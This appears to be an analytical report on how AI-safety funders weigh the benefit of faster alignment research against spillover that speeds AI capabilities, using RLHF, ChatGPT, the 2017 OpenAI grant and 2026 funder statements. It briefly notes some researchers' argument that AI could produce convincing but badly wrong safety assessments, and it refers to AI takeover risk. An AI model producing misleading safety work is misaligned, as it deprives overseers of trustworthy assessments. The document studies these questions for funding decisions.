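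The product column of the table is uncertain for a different reason. Christiano's own colleagues prepared RLHF for use in products, so OpenAI had it ready as soon as it became valuable. If they had published the method and left the product work to others, companies might have taken longer to adopt it. The argument from timing is strongest for a safety team that starts early and leaves commercial development to others, which OpenAI's team didn't entirely do.

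I think researchers who worked on RLHF between 2017 and 2020 deserve somewhat more credit for the head start than blame for the products, but much less credit than the first row of the table suggests.

### What would settle a case

Independent invention would be the most direct evidence. If a group that shares no staff with the grantee and has no access to its results arrives at the same method six months later, the grant's speedup was about six months. Such evidence is rare because most alignment researchers publish. After OpenAI published its 2017 paper, nobody who followed the field could invent RLHF independently. Useful evidence would have to come from records of projects that were under way before the method was published, such as dated research proposals or internal company documents.

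It is easier to observe how long unconnected companies take to adopt a published method, but the answer depends on the starting date. Huyen found only three big companies using RLHF in May 2023, almost six years after the 2017 paper but only five months after ChatGPT. Adoption looks far from inevitable when measured from the paper, but five months is too short to show much. The fairest starting point is when the method became commercially worthwhile, which for RLHF was probably between those dates. All the leading companies now use it, so Christiano was right that it would spread, but they had ChatGPT's example to follow.

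A company could also test whether substitutes for RLHF sell. It would train the same model once with RLHF and once with a substitute, putting equal effort into each, and offer each version through the same interface to a random half of its customers. It would then compare how many customers keep paying and how often each version embarrasses the company, including when users attack it. Sydney differed from ChatGPT in its model, its access to the web and probably the care that went into its training, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from RLHF.

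### Training methods found by AI agents

In 2026, in a study by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic's AI agents cheaply found training fixes for sycophancy and jailbreaks. If a philanthropist had paid an outside group to develop similar fixes, the group would probably have had them only a short time before the company did.

Nearly all the agents' proposals for sycophancy built on the same earlier technique, but this is weak evidence that others would have invented the method independently, because the agents were copies of one model and shared their results. It would be much stronger evidence if a competitor had reached the same method with a different model before seeing Anthropic's paper. It is also too early to learn much from which companies have adopted the methods, because Anthropic published the study only in August 2026.

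Anthropic already had a good substitute in its usual alignment training, which did somewhat better on the simulated audit than the training that another AI had devised. The new approach may be cheaper, but on this evidence a company would not need it to sell its model. That suggests little spillover from better products and a weaker commercial reason to adopt the approach quickly.

Companies also have a stronger commercial reason to fix some failures than others. They would probably pay to fix jailbreaks without help from philanthropists, because jailbreaks embarrass them in public. Many users like it when a model agrees with them, so a company could lose customers by fixing sycophancy. Customers can't complain about deception they never notice, so companies have less commercial reason to fix it.

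A funder who wants to avoid paying for what companies would do anyway might prefer methods that don't make companies money. Those methods should also have less spillover, but companies may never use them. Suppose a grant produces a test for hidden deception two years before any company would have built one. If there is a 25% chance that companies adopt the test when it appears, and they otherwise ignore it, the average speedup is 25% of 24 months, or 6 months. A jailbreak fix that every company adopts immediately, but would have developed a month later, speeds things up by one month.

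## How much of the gain is lost if the work also speeds up AI?

Companies are quickest to adopt alignment methods that make them money, and they can spend that money on building more powerful AI. A funder has to weigh this form of spillover against the grant's safety benefits. In the most debated case, guesses about how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive because of RLHF and ChatGPT range from a few days to almost four months.

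### Products, money, rivals and shared code

A model that follows instructions is easier to sell than one that ignores them. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* presents this as an advantage, suggesting that aligned AI could become the competitive choice once reliability earns money, much as solar and wind power did when they became cheaper than fossil fuels in many places. It also compares this shift to the spread of RLHF. If so, companies will need little persuading to use alignment methods, but the extra sales will also help pay for the next, more capable model.

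A successful product also attracts rivals and investment to the whole industry. Oliver Habryka, who argued with Christiano about whether RLHF was inevitable, worried about this as well as the lost time. He thought Microsoft and Google would be less careful than the existing AI labs, and that regulating AI would be much harder with both racing to build it. A commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that they can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't, and that a series of startling products might make the public more supportive of regulation.

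Safety projects can also speed up AI by supplying techniques and code. *What just happened?*, a critical history by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, says John Schulman presented WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, partly as an alignment project, because a model that can look things up might be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment worked on it. As the author understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and someone on the team described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web". This account rests on colleagues' recollections, but it suggests that a funder should ask what else a team will build. The history also says Dario Amodei justified scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly by saying that alignment research needed stronger models. Christiano thinks the best case against safety researchers at OpenAI is that they helped to train large language models.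 He thinks RLHF did much less harm.

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to them. He worries mainly about the power that even an obedient superintelligence would give people, such as the power to design a virus. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful for creating pandemic agents. This shows how cheaply people can remove a model's safeguards, which is a reason to lower *v*, the protection gained from each month of alignment progress. It doesn't show that alignment research made the model more capable.

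### How much spillover can a grant afford?

In the formula, a grant does more good than harm if

**s × k × v > c × d**

So the work still has a net benefit if its spillover is less than *s* × *k* × *v* ÷ *d* months. This limit was three months in the starting case, but it drops quickly under less optimistic assumptions. The table keeps the speedup at six months and *d* at 0.1 percentage points.

| Carry-over, *k* | Protection per month gained, *v* | Largest spillover before the grant does harm |
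|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 9 days |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 9 days |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 22 hours |

A funder who accepts the first row can ignore a spillover of a few days, but even one day matters to a funder who accepts the last row because they think the grant improves only one method among many and AI will soon redo most of the work.

### Ten billion dollars and a few weeks

Christiano made what he called wild guesses about how much his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI. He put himself among the 100 people who sped it up the most, though not in the top ten, and thought he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent during that time. Three tenths of a percent of four years is 4.4 days, which fits his estimate that he brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

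In general, he expects safety research to account for only a small part of AI progress, because few people do it, they aren't trying to speed AI up, and each extra person adds less to a crowded field. That is a reasonable starting point for a typical grant, but it is less convincing for OpenAI in those years, when people concerned about safety led some of its most important projects.

The larger estimates are for the release of ChatGPT, which Habryka thought was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano called this totally unreasonable until he realised how broadly Habryka defined AI investment. Habryka put the 2023 total at $200–500 billion, including about $100 billion in new companies, with the rest inside large ones such as Google and Microsoft. He guessed that the total varies by about half from year to year, and that half of this variation, or $50–125 billion,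 depends on things like which products take off. ChatGPT would have to account for only 8–20% of that amount to match his $10 billion estimate, which seemed modest for the biggest AI product in years.

Relative to Habryka's baseline for spending, $10 billion is an increase of 2–5%, a figure Christiano was probably willing to accept. If progress were proportional to spending, spending 2–5% more for a year would save 7 to 18 days. Allowing for diminishing returns and other complications, Christiano guessed that the increase would save less than a week if it lasted only a year, and that a 2–5% increase in total investment would save one to two weeks. His overall estimate for the release, which he said he hadn't thought about much, was one to four weeks.

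Habryka thought much of the money ChatGPT attracted would go directly into building AGI, so he counted it as three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment. That would raise an estimate of 1–2 weeks to 3–10 weeks. He also allowed for a small chance that the release had greatly intensified the race between companies, which brought his estimate to 8–16 weeks.

Another commenter thought Habryka's base was much too high. If four big companies each spent $50 billion on AI, at $300,000 per worker for salary and $600,000 for equipment, each would have about 55,000 people working on AI, out of a total workforce of only about 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed that the major companies spent $50 billion combined. On that base, an extra $10 billion would be a 20% increase, and the proportional estimate would rise to 73 days. But a narrower definition of AI investment would also exclude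 some of the $10 billion, so the true percentage could be much lower.

Christiano also suggested asking how much investment was brought forward, and by how long. Bringing investment forward by the few months between ChatGPT and GPT-4 matters much less than adding money that would otherwise never have been invested.

| Who guessed | What sped up AI | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
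| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | Releasing ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | Releasing ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

Nobody has measured any of these effects. The ChatGPT figures are also for the release of a product, which was a separate decision from developing RLHF, the method behind it. OpenAI could have used RLHF without releasing a free public chatbot, or released a chatbot trained another way. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so his figure for the method would be at least 4–8 weeks. Christiano thought supervised training would have had much the same effect, so his figure would be close to zero.

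Suppose that safety researchers brought RLHF forward by a year and that half of this gain carries over. If *v* equals *d*, their work could speed up AI by up to six months without doing net harm, and Habryka's highest figure for ChatGPT is well within that. If *v* is a tenth of *d*, the limit falls to 18 days. Christiano's few days would still be acceptable, but Habryka's four weeks would not. So the argument over days and weeks hardly matters to funders who think *v* equals *d*, but it matters a great deal to those who think *v* is a tenth of *d*.

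### Does a small early push grow?

Conjecture argues that a small speedup in AI progress can do much more damage than it seems to at the time. Progress often looks exponential until a line of research is exhausted, so a slight gain now could make the first lethal AGI arrive significantly sooner.

Suppose that AI capability, measured on some suitable scale, triples every year, and that a safety project makes AI 1% more capable than it would have been. If the scale starts at 100, the project adds one point. After four years, everything has grown 81-fold and the difference is 81 points, which looks like a large effect. But AI is still only 1% more capable than it would have been, and it reaches any given level only slightly sooner:

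**ln(1.01) ÷ ln(3) = 0.0091 years, or about 3.3 days**

The answer is 3.3 days whether that level is one year away or twenty.

Accelerating growth doesn't change this by itself. If the pace of progress depends only on how advanced AI already is, a one-off push skips a short stretch of development, and every later milestone arrives earlier by the time that stretch would have taken. Early pushes can still save more time than late ones, because progress may have been slower early on. If capability was growing by only 50% a year, a 1% gain saved 9 days.

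A push would move dates by much more only if it were larger or sped up growth itself, for example by attracting investment that wouldn't have come otherwise.

| What changes | Later dates move forward by |
|---|---|
| One gain of 1% | 3.3 days |
| One gain of 10% | 32 days |
| Growth 1% faster for one year | 3.7 days |
| Growth 1% faster from now on, with dangerous AI ten years away | 36 days |
| A hundred separate gains of 1% | 11 months |

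The last row supports Conjecture's worry about what happens if every alignment researcher excuses a small acceleration.

### Would the progress have come later anyway, and faster?

An overhang is AI capability that existing models or hardware make possible but nobody has yet achieved, so it can appear suddenly later. Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would have created one. People would have underestimated language models for longer, making progress slower at first and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He also thought it would be significantly better if the training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion instead of $1 billion. A company already spending that much presumably has less room to multiply its spending quickly. He expected such effects to cancel most of the benefit of holding back.

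If three quarters of a delay disappears in this way, a method that seems to bring dangerous AI eight days closer would bring it only two days closer. A smoother path might also leave more time to react near the end, which could further reduce the harm from the spillover.

Conjecture replies that eliminating an overhang means discovering AI capabilities faster. For instance, it thinks the delay before chain-of-thought prompting became widely known drastically slowed progress. Nobody has a good theory of which capabilities are safe in which models. A technique that is harmless in GPT-3 may be harmful in GPT-4, and if people discover it early, companies will build it into later models sooner. Conjecture therefore wants an overwhelming case, not just a plausible one, before anyone advances AI for the sake of safety. People already gain money and prestige by finding reasons to do so, and any one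 group can go ahead without consulting the others.

*What just happened?* objects more specifically that speeding up one part of AI development does little harm only if another part is holding AI back. People have used overhangs to justify faster progress on algorithms, more investment, greater public awareness and better use of existing models. If they speed up all of these, very little is left to slow AI down later. Hardware supply was the strongest remaining candidate, but companies have since spent enormous sums on it. AI investment accounted for 39% of real economic growth in the United States in the first nine months of 2025. Some safety researchers also take seriously the idea that AI could soon improve its own software explosively without more chips. *What just happened?* doesn't expect this, but points out that anyone who does can't also rely on hardware to limit the damage.

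Christiano's argument still holds in part if a funder can name the bottleneck. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the supply of chips will determine when dangerous AI arrives and a 50% chance that algorithms will. An improvement in algorithms that would bring dangerous AI eight days closer if algorithms were certain to be the bottleneck then brings it four days closer on average. But a funder who relies on this argument can't also use it to excuse a project that speeds up chip production.

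### Which week is lost?

Christiano gave another reason for not worrying much about small accelerations. In 2018, people weren't doing much each week to reduce the risk from AI, so he didn't think bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week did major harm, and he thought it might even be good.

Whether he is right depends on whether the field loses an early week of alignment work or a late one. Suppose that 50 people worked on alignment in 2018 and that 1,000 will work on it in the final year before dangerous AI (these numbers are invented). If people join the field because they see how capable AI has become, speeding up AI early also makes them join earlier. The field then loses a week from when it was small, or 50 person-weeks. But if new researchers finish their degrees each summer whatever AI companies do, the field loses a week at the end, or 1,000 person-weeks. Both kinds of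 growth surely happen, and *d* could differ by up to a factor of 20 depending on the mix. Little of this discount applies to a grant made in 2026, because the years when few people worked on alignment are over.

Others argue that getting language models earlier gave researchers more useful time. Much alignment writing from before these models assumed that an AGI would behave like an ordinary computer program, and some of it may have been a dead end. If so, the useful time starts when researchers can study something like the system they are worried about.

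In the example below, a push brings language models forward from 2022 to 2020. The dates are invented.

| Case | Language models arrive | Dangerous AI arrives | Time to study language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 2022 | 2034 | 12 years |
| Both arrive two years sooner | 2020 | 2032 | 12 years |
| Dangerous AI arrives one year sooner | 2020 | 2033 | 13 years |
| Dangerous AI arrives three years sooner | 2020 | 2031 | 11 years |

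One participant in that discussion guessed that language models always arrive a fairly predictable time before AGI, because they are impressive and practical enough to drive its development. If so, the time for studying them would stay about the same. Someone who agrees with Soares that the hardest problems need decades of theory would also count the years before language models, and so see a loss of one to three years in all three cases with a push. Either way, the argument gives little support to new grants, since researchers already have language models to study.

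### When delay itself costs lives

The formula counts a month of delay only as a chance to reduce risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence could prevent many such deaths if it goes well. The paper compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Its analysis considers only the interests of people alive now.

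In his simplest model, people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence. With it, they could expect another 1,400, if medicine lowered everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately therefore raises life expectancy if

**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any risk below about 97%. A critic objected that the same arithmetic would approve of killing 97% of humanity to give the survivors 1,400 years each, which most people would find monstrous.

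That model compares launching now with never launching, whereas spillover usually moves the date by only days or months. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 5 million people die in a month, or 0.06% of 8 billion. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, and only people alive today count, a month's delay is worth it only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points. With *d* at 0.1, the delay is worth it, but the net harm from AI arriving a month sooner falls from 0.1 points to about 0.04. Delay looks worse in Bostrom's model, where people have an average of 40 more years to live at a constant risk of death. One person in 40 then dies each year, or about 0.2% a month. With *d* still at 0.1, AI arriving a month sooner does more good than harm, so spillover counts in the grant's favour.

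A funder's values can therefore change whether a grant's net value is positive or negative. Caring more about the future in general multiplies the gain and the loss by the same factor, but counting deaths during a delay changes only the value of the lost month. For someone who gives full weight to all future generations, even a tiny change in the chance of extinction outweighs those deaths, so *d* stays close to 0.1.

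Bostrom's more detailed models also allow AI to become safer over time. He assumes that safety research makes moderate progress before AGI exists, then very rapid progress for a few weeks or months once people can study the real system. Progress stays fast for about another year and eventually becomes very slow. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Spillover that brings AGI sooner could then be harmless or even helpful, but spillover that shortens the pause would do great harm.

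A grant that speeds up AGI doesn't make anyone more likely to pause afterwards, and if it also attracts more competitors, a pause becomes harder. Bostrom warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good, for instance by letting an overhang of chips and algorithms build up. He doesn't recommend a particular policy. In his preface to a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says he left out the question of how to minimise existential risk. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nonetheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

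### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

In 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) says the case for the grant depended mainly on a partnership in which Holden Karnofsky, the funder's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. The write-up doesn't estimate how much the grant might speed up AI.

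Six years later, Remmelt (2023), in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, asked what would have happened without this and similar funding. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the grant was quite likely Open Philanthropy's best ever, because it had bought influence over OpenAI cheaply. NickLaing objected that the grant could be strongly harmful even if it contributed only 0.001% to speeding up the race. Greenblatt answered that making AI progress 0.001% faster would be an amazingly good trade if it also made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, but he thought the actual acceleration was probably far greater. NickLaing suspected that a 0.1% acceleration would outweigh the 5%, though he said a decent counterargument could change his mind.

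Greenblatt thought the money had little effect compared with the people. He guessed that staff who joined OpenAI with effective altruist or similar motives had brought powerful AI closer by six months to three years, a larger figure than most people he talked to would give. He noted that most of these staff would have worked there without the grant. The table shows how much these guesses matter. It applies the percentages to ten years of AI progress, uses invented values for the grant's share of the staff effect, and keeps *d* at 0.1.

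| Assumption | Dangerous AI arrives sooner by | Fall in risk needed to compensate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is 0.001% faster | 53 minutes | 0.0001 |
| Progress is 0.1% faster | 3.7 days | 0.012 |
| The grant caused 1% of a six-month staff effect | 1.8 days | 0.006 |
| The grant caused 10% of a three-year staff effect | 110 days | 0.36 |

The required benefit in the last row is about 3,000 times as large as in the first. Nobody knows whether being 5% more focused on alignment would reduce the risk by enough, or even what "5% more focused" means. It could refer to staff, computing power or the attention of OpenAI's leaders, and a company could increase one of these without the others.

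One commenter thought the grant had already proved worthwhile because OpenAI had just promised to devote 20% of its computing power to alignment over four years. Another, Will Aldred, pointed out that the promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured *so far*. He cited a figure that training compute grows about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total grew at that rate for four years, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.1% of the 2027 amount.

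In an interview quoted in the same discussion, Karnofsky agreed that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, but said it was highly debatable whether OpenAI had been a negative force. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The next day, one forum user still called the grant a good bet, but worried that Altman would return and remove the safety-focused members of the board. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Anyone who values the grant for the influence it bought has to judge how much of that influence remained.

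## What do funders' own statements and grants show?

No funder has published a price for a month of alignment speedup, so any evidence of how funders value one has to come from their spending and their statements about AI. Coefficient Giving has said more than most, largely through Ajeya Cotra.

### Choosing people before plans

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that between 2015 and 2022, most of the funder's technical safety grants were based on rules of thumb such as "This person's a cool researcher and they care about AI safety." Staff had not worked out how, for example, research into the insides of neural networks would lead to a technique that helps prevent an AI takeover. Without knowing that, they couldn't have said how many months a grant would save or what those months were worth. The early grants therefore can't reveal how much staff valued a month, because staff weren't using such a value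 to choose them.

Cotra thinks there was a reasonable case for working this way. Forming a detailed view of each research direction takes months, during which the funder gives out little money. Afterwards it will probably still be uncertain and want to fund several directions, so it might as well do that from the start and rely on advisers. Emergencies also leave no time to form a detailed view. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, hundreds of people lost, or feared losing, grants its foundation had promised them. Cotra, who had never made a grant before, made about 50 replacement grants in roughly six weeks.

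After taking over the technical safety programme in late 2023, Cotra tried the opposite approach, with a narrow call for benchmarks that test AI agents on hard, realistic tasks, which led to $25 million of grants. A companion call for other evidence about AI's effects on the world, such as surveys and controlled trials, led to another $2–3 million. She accepts that a critic could say she might have funded twice as much work, across ten areas, with far less effort.

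Cotra spent the $25 million to get early warning of whether capable agents were coming, and the approach was largely her own. The spending therefore doesn't show that the whole organisation expected such agents soon. She had hoped her managers would debate the approach with her until the organisation reached a shared view, but they were somewhat sceptical and short of time, and told her she could go ahead if she wanted to. A different head of the programme might well have spent the money differently.

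### Buying AI labour

When Cotra gave the interview in October 2025, more than 80% of the funder's grant money paid salaries. She thinks AI may do the work better than most human grantees in a few years, and that if it does, most of the money should go to buying access to AI models or renting chips to run them.

In Anthropic's study of automated alignment, human researchers cost $150 an hour and AI agents cost $4. At those rates, $1 billion buys about 6.7 million hours of researchers' work or 250 million hours of agents' work. On some problems an hour of an agent's time is worth less than an hour of a researcher's, and the price may not stay at $4, but a funder who expects anything like this ratio has to ask which work it should pay people to do now.

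Cotra wants funders to prepare by repeatedly testing how well AI can do their grantees' jobs. If AI is very good at mathematics, for instance, a funder might move money towards mathematical safety research, because the same budget would buy much more of it. She also suggests tracking AI labour as a separate share of spending. A funder that expects crunch time in six years could then check whether that share is growing fast enough to make up much of the budget by then.

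Funders may not be able to buy AI labour when they need it, even if they have the money. A company well ahead of its rivals might keep its best models to itself, or charge outsiders a huge price because it wants the chips to train its next model. Cotra thinks AI labour will probably still be for sale at the start of crunch time, since the leading companies have been close together and need customers, but she is much less sure about what happens after that. A funder can protect itself against high prices by owning shares in chip makers such as Nvidia, or by owning chips and renting them out until it needs them, though it would still need a deal with an AI company to run the latest models on those chips.

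A funder's habits could be another obstacle. At Coefficient Giving, a fairly junior employee usually finds a grant and persuades a manager, who then persuades someone more senior. Cotra doubts that anyone would trust this process with spending a billion dollars on one kind of automated research. AI might also become excellent at safety research while remaining poor at grantmaking, so the funder's staff wouldn't notice from their daily work that it was time to spend.

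All this makes slow spending hard to interpret. A funder that holds back money in 2026 may think that a month gained now is worth little, or that AI labour will soon let each dollar buy many more months. It may also be slow at making grants.

### A billion dollars and too few grantmakers

In May 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year with money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It was also advising dozens of other AI safety funders. While recruiting staff that month, it said its AI timelines were getting shorter, so it was putting more effort into creating new projects. Its staff look for a gap, such as the lack of a credible scorecard for AI companies, then find a founder and help the project start quickly. They had concluded that many important gaps would stay open if they waited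 for good applications.

Creating an organisation makes more sense if Forethought is right that a shortage of working organisations limits how much a large funder can usefully spend when time is short. Otherwise it seems an odd choice for a funder in a hurry, because it takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing a grant.

Coefficient Giving didn't give a date for its shorter timelines. It mentioned that many employees of leading AI companies increasingly expected full automation of AI research within a year or two, but it didn't adopt that forecast. Seven months earlier, Cotra had given a personal forecast that AI better than the best human experts at any job they can do remotely would probably arrive in the early 2030s. The recruitment drive also didn't cover spillover or what companies would do without the grants.

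### Jaan Tallinn's money and other people's advice

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, is another major donor. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025) reports that his donations funded $51 million in grants in 2024. He had committed to at least $42 million, which was 20,000 times the year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether, $2,100. If the lowest price had been half that, his commitment would have halved too, regardless of his views on AI.

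A reader asked Tallinn whether he had a plan for giving away his money given his timelines. He replied that he didn't, that his timelines were "quite uncertain", and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it wouldn't be obvious what to spend it on. That last point is a problem for the mathematical models in which funders with short timelines should spend faster, because those models rest on the assumption that more money always buys more useful research. A donor could value every month highly and still spend slowly because they can't find anything good to fund.

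Tallinn has said more about speeding up AI, but mostly in connection with his investments. He and Moskovitz both invested early in Anthropic. Critics ask why someone who worries about AI would invest in it, and Tallinn answers that they usually assume, wrongly, that AI would have come much more slowly without his money. He still accepts the criticism as fair under functional decision theory, which holds, roughly, that people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. Several cautious investors who reason alike might make a large difference, even though one alone makes little. He says that his own policy resembles Moskovitz's and that he is open to improving it.

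He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause on the most advanced AI experiments. That suggests he thinks delay would be useful, so he would presumably give *d*, the harm from losing a month, a positive value. We can't infer from this how much spillover he would accept from an alignment grant.

Much of Tallinn's giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which collects applications and asks a changing group of independent assessors to recommend grants. His priorities guide the assessors, but SFF says they can, and sometimes do, support work outside those priorities. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists twelve assessors. They included Nate Soares, who thinks the hardest alignment problems need decades of serial work, and Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who warned against plans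 that depend on the crucial events happening in 2027. The resulting list of grants combines the judgements of people who may disagree about nearly every term in the formula.

The 2026 list is consistent with many theories about what the fund believes. It includes about $1.3 million for the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters expect AI to take over AI research very soon, and about $200,000 for a network working on the theoretical foundations of agents. PauseAI Global, which campaigns to stop the AI race, received about $1.5 million. The list also includes money for longevity research and for a conference on applied category theory, a branch of mathematics.

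The *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* requires grantees to release their work as open source by default, with exceptions such as designs for tamper-evident hardware that publication might weaken. Companies can then adopt a safety method without paying for it, and can also use anything in it that makes their models more capable. The fund presents the rule as a policy on intellectual property, so the rule is not good evidence that the fund considers this spillover harmless.

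Almost all of SFF's growth in 2026 came from a second donor, Moskovitz, so it doesn't show that shorter timelines made Tallinn spend faster. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) put the previous year's total at $34.33 million, of which about $29 million went to AI. In 2026, the main round alone came to $63.64 million, more than twice the top of the fund's own estimate. Many of the 2026 grants have both Tallinn and Moskovitz as donors. Adding up the individual amounts gives about $29 million from Moskovitz and about $34 million from Tallinn, roughly what the fund gave out the year before.

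### Staff who hold views of their own

In a 2023 comment, Oliver Habryka, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI 8–16 weeks closer. This is the clearest view on spillover from anyone at the fund, but the other managers could have voted for the same grants without accepting his figure. The fund's six-month stipend for an independent researcher is also weak evidence of the fund's views, since a manager could approve it because the researcher is promising, because time is short or because it is cheap.

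The UK's AI Security Institute, a public body, is a similar case. It funds outside research through the Alignment Project, and some of its researchers have argued that AI could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments. Anyone who accepts that argument should expect a higher carry-over. But the researchers made it in a paper, which doesn't show that the institute uses it to choose grants.

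| Funder | Stated belief | Funding choice | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Its timelines are getting shorter (no date given) | About $1 billion in AI grants expected in 2026, with more effort on creating projects | Its recruitment drive, May 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving (Cotra's own view) | AI will probably beat top experts at remote work in the early 2030s | $25 million for agent benchmarks; a proposal to buy AI labour later | 80,000 Hours |
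| Jaan Tallinn | His timelines are "quite uncertain" | $51 million of grants in 2024, with a minimum tied to the price of ether | Tallinn |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Donors' priorities guide assessors but don't bind them | $63.64 million in the 2026 main round | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Long-Term Future Fund (Habryka's own view) | Releasing ChatGPT brought powerful AI 8–16 weeks closer | Small grants, including stipends for individuals | Habryka's 2023 comments; the fund's list of borderline cases |
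| UK AI Security Institute (some researchers' view) | AI may produce safety research that is convincing but wrong | Outside alignment research, through the Alignment Project | Bowkis and colleagues |

The first row is the only one in which a funder says that a change in its timelines changed how it spends. In these statements, no funder puts a value on speeding up alignment by a month or estimates how soon companies would have adopted a grantee's method anyway.

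A funder's public silence is weak evidence that it has no view. Cotra said Open Philanthropy once planned to publish the grants it rejected, with its reasons, but gave up on being that open. It has since become more cautious about explaining itself, because it now has opponents who search its publications for anything embarrassing and because many organisations depend on it.

### Why two funders might disagree about a grant but not about a month

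While recruiting staff in May 2026, Coefficient Giving said that when it hires one fewer grantmaker, tens of millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. A commenter doubted this and named five organisations that he said could put an extra $10 million to good use: Palisade Research, Apollo Research, METR, the research training programme MATS and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary assessors who look into applicants for a month or two and then move millions of dollars. He argued that Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same if these assessors do the job well, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop if they don't.

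A member of Coefficient Giving's staff gave several reasons why a group the funder admires might still be short of money:

- The group wants a wider range of donors, and money from anyone else is harder to find.
- More money would do some good, but less per dollar than the funder's other options.
- The group only recently became able to use more money, and staff can't recheck every grantee every few months.
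- The group is in the queue for renewal, and nobody has had time to look at it.

He added that sometimes the group has just won a large grant and the news hasn't spread. He also said that temporary assessors mostly respond to applications, while his own team would spend much of its time on strategy and finding founders.

Other evidence supports these explanations, though they warrant some caution because they come from the funder being criticised. Another reader pointed out that almost all of the five organisations had received money from Coefficient Giving, most within the past year. Four of the five then appeared in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list, with amounts from about $0.3 million for Apollo to about $2.2 million for METR. The two funders seem to agree about these groups more than the commenter implied.

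Funders on both sides also want more donors. Tallinn has described his fund's money as "ridiculously contested", and the fund now offers some applicants matching pledges, under which it might give two dollars for every dollar they raise elsewhere. The fund is deliberately leaving part of these applicants' budgets for other donors to cover.

Rules about who can apply have a similar effect. The Survival and Flourishing Fund can't support an independent researcher who has no registered organisation to receive the money. A six-month stipend for such a person could therefore appear on the Long-Term Future Fund's list of grants but not on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's, even if both funds thought it was excellent. A full round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund takes six to eight months. The fund also makes faster grants, usually within a month of approval, but someone who needs a quick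 decision may still apply elsewhere.

Two funders can place the same value on a month and still make grants of very different sizes. Suppose they agree in every detail about a research group that can make good use of $1 million. The first funder gives the group $900,000 in March. By September, the group can make good use of only $100,000 more, so the second funder gives that amount, a ninth of the first grant.

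Or suppose both funders think a different grant would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.002 percentage points per million dollars. The first funder has enough proposals to spend its whole budget at 0.003 or better, so it rejects the grant. The second has fewer good proposals and accepts anything above 0.001, so it approves the grant. They disagree about funding it only because they have different alternatives.

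Agreement on a grant can be just as misleading about how funders value a month of speedup. One funder might believe that a grant saves six months, each worth 0.01 points after allowing for carry-over. Another might think it saves one month, worth 0.06 points. Both value the grant at 0.06 points and make it, although their values for a month differ by a factor of six.

Comparing a funder with its own past avoids some of these problems, because its rules and main donor often stay the same. Coefficient Giving's move towards creating projects is therefore the most informative choice in the table. But beliefs about AI only partly explain the change. The funder also closed an open call for proposals to free up staff for the new work, though it would rather have kept the call running.
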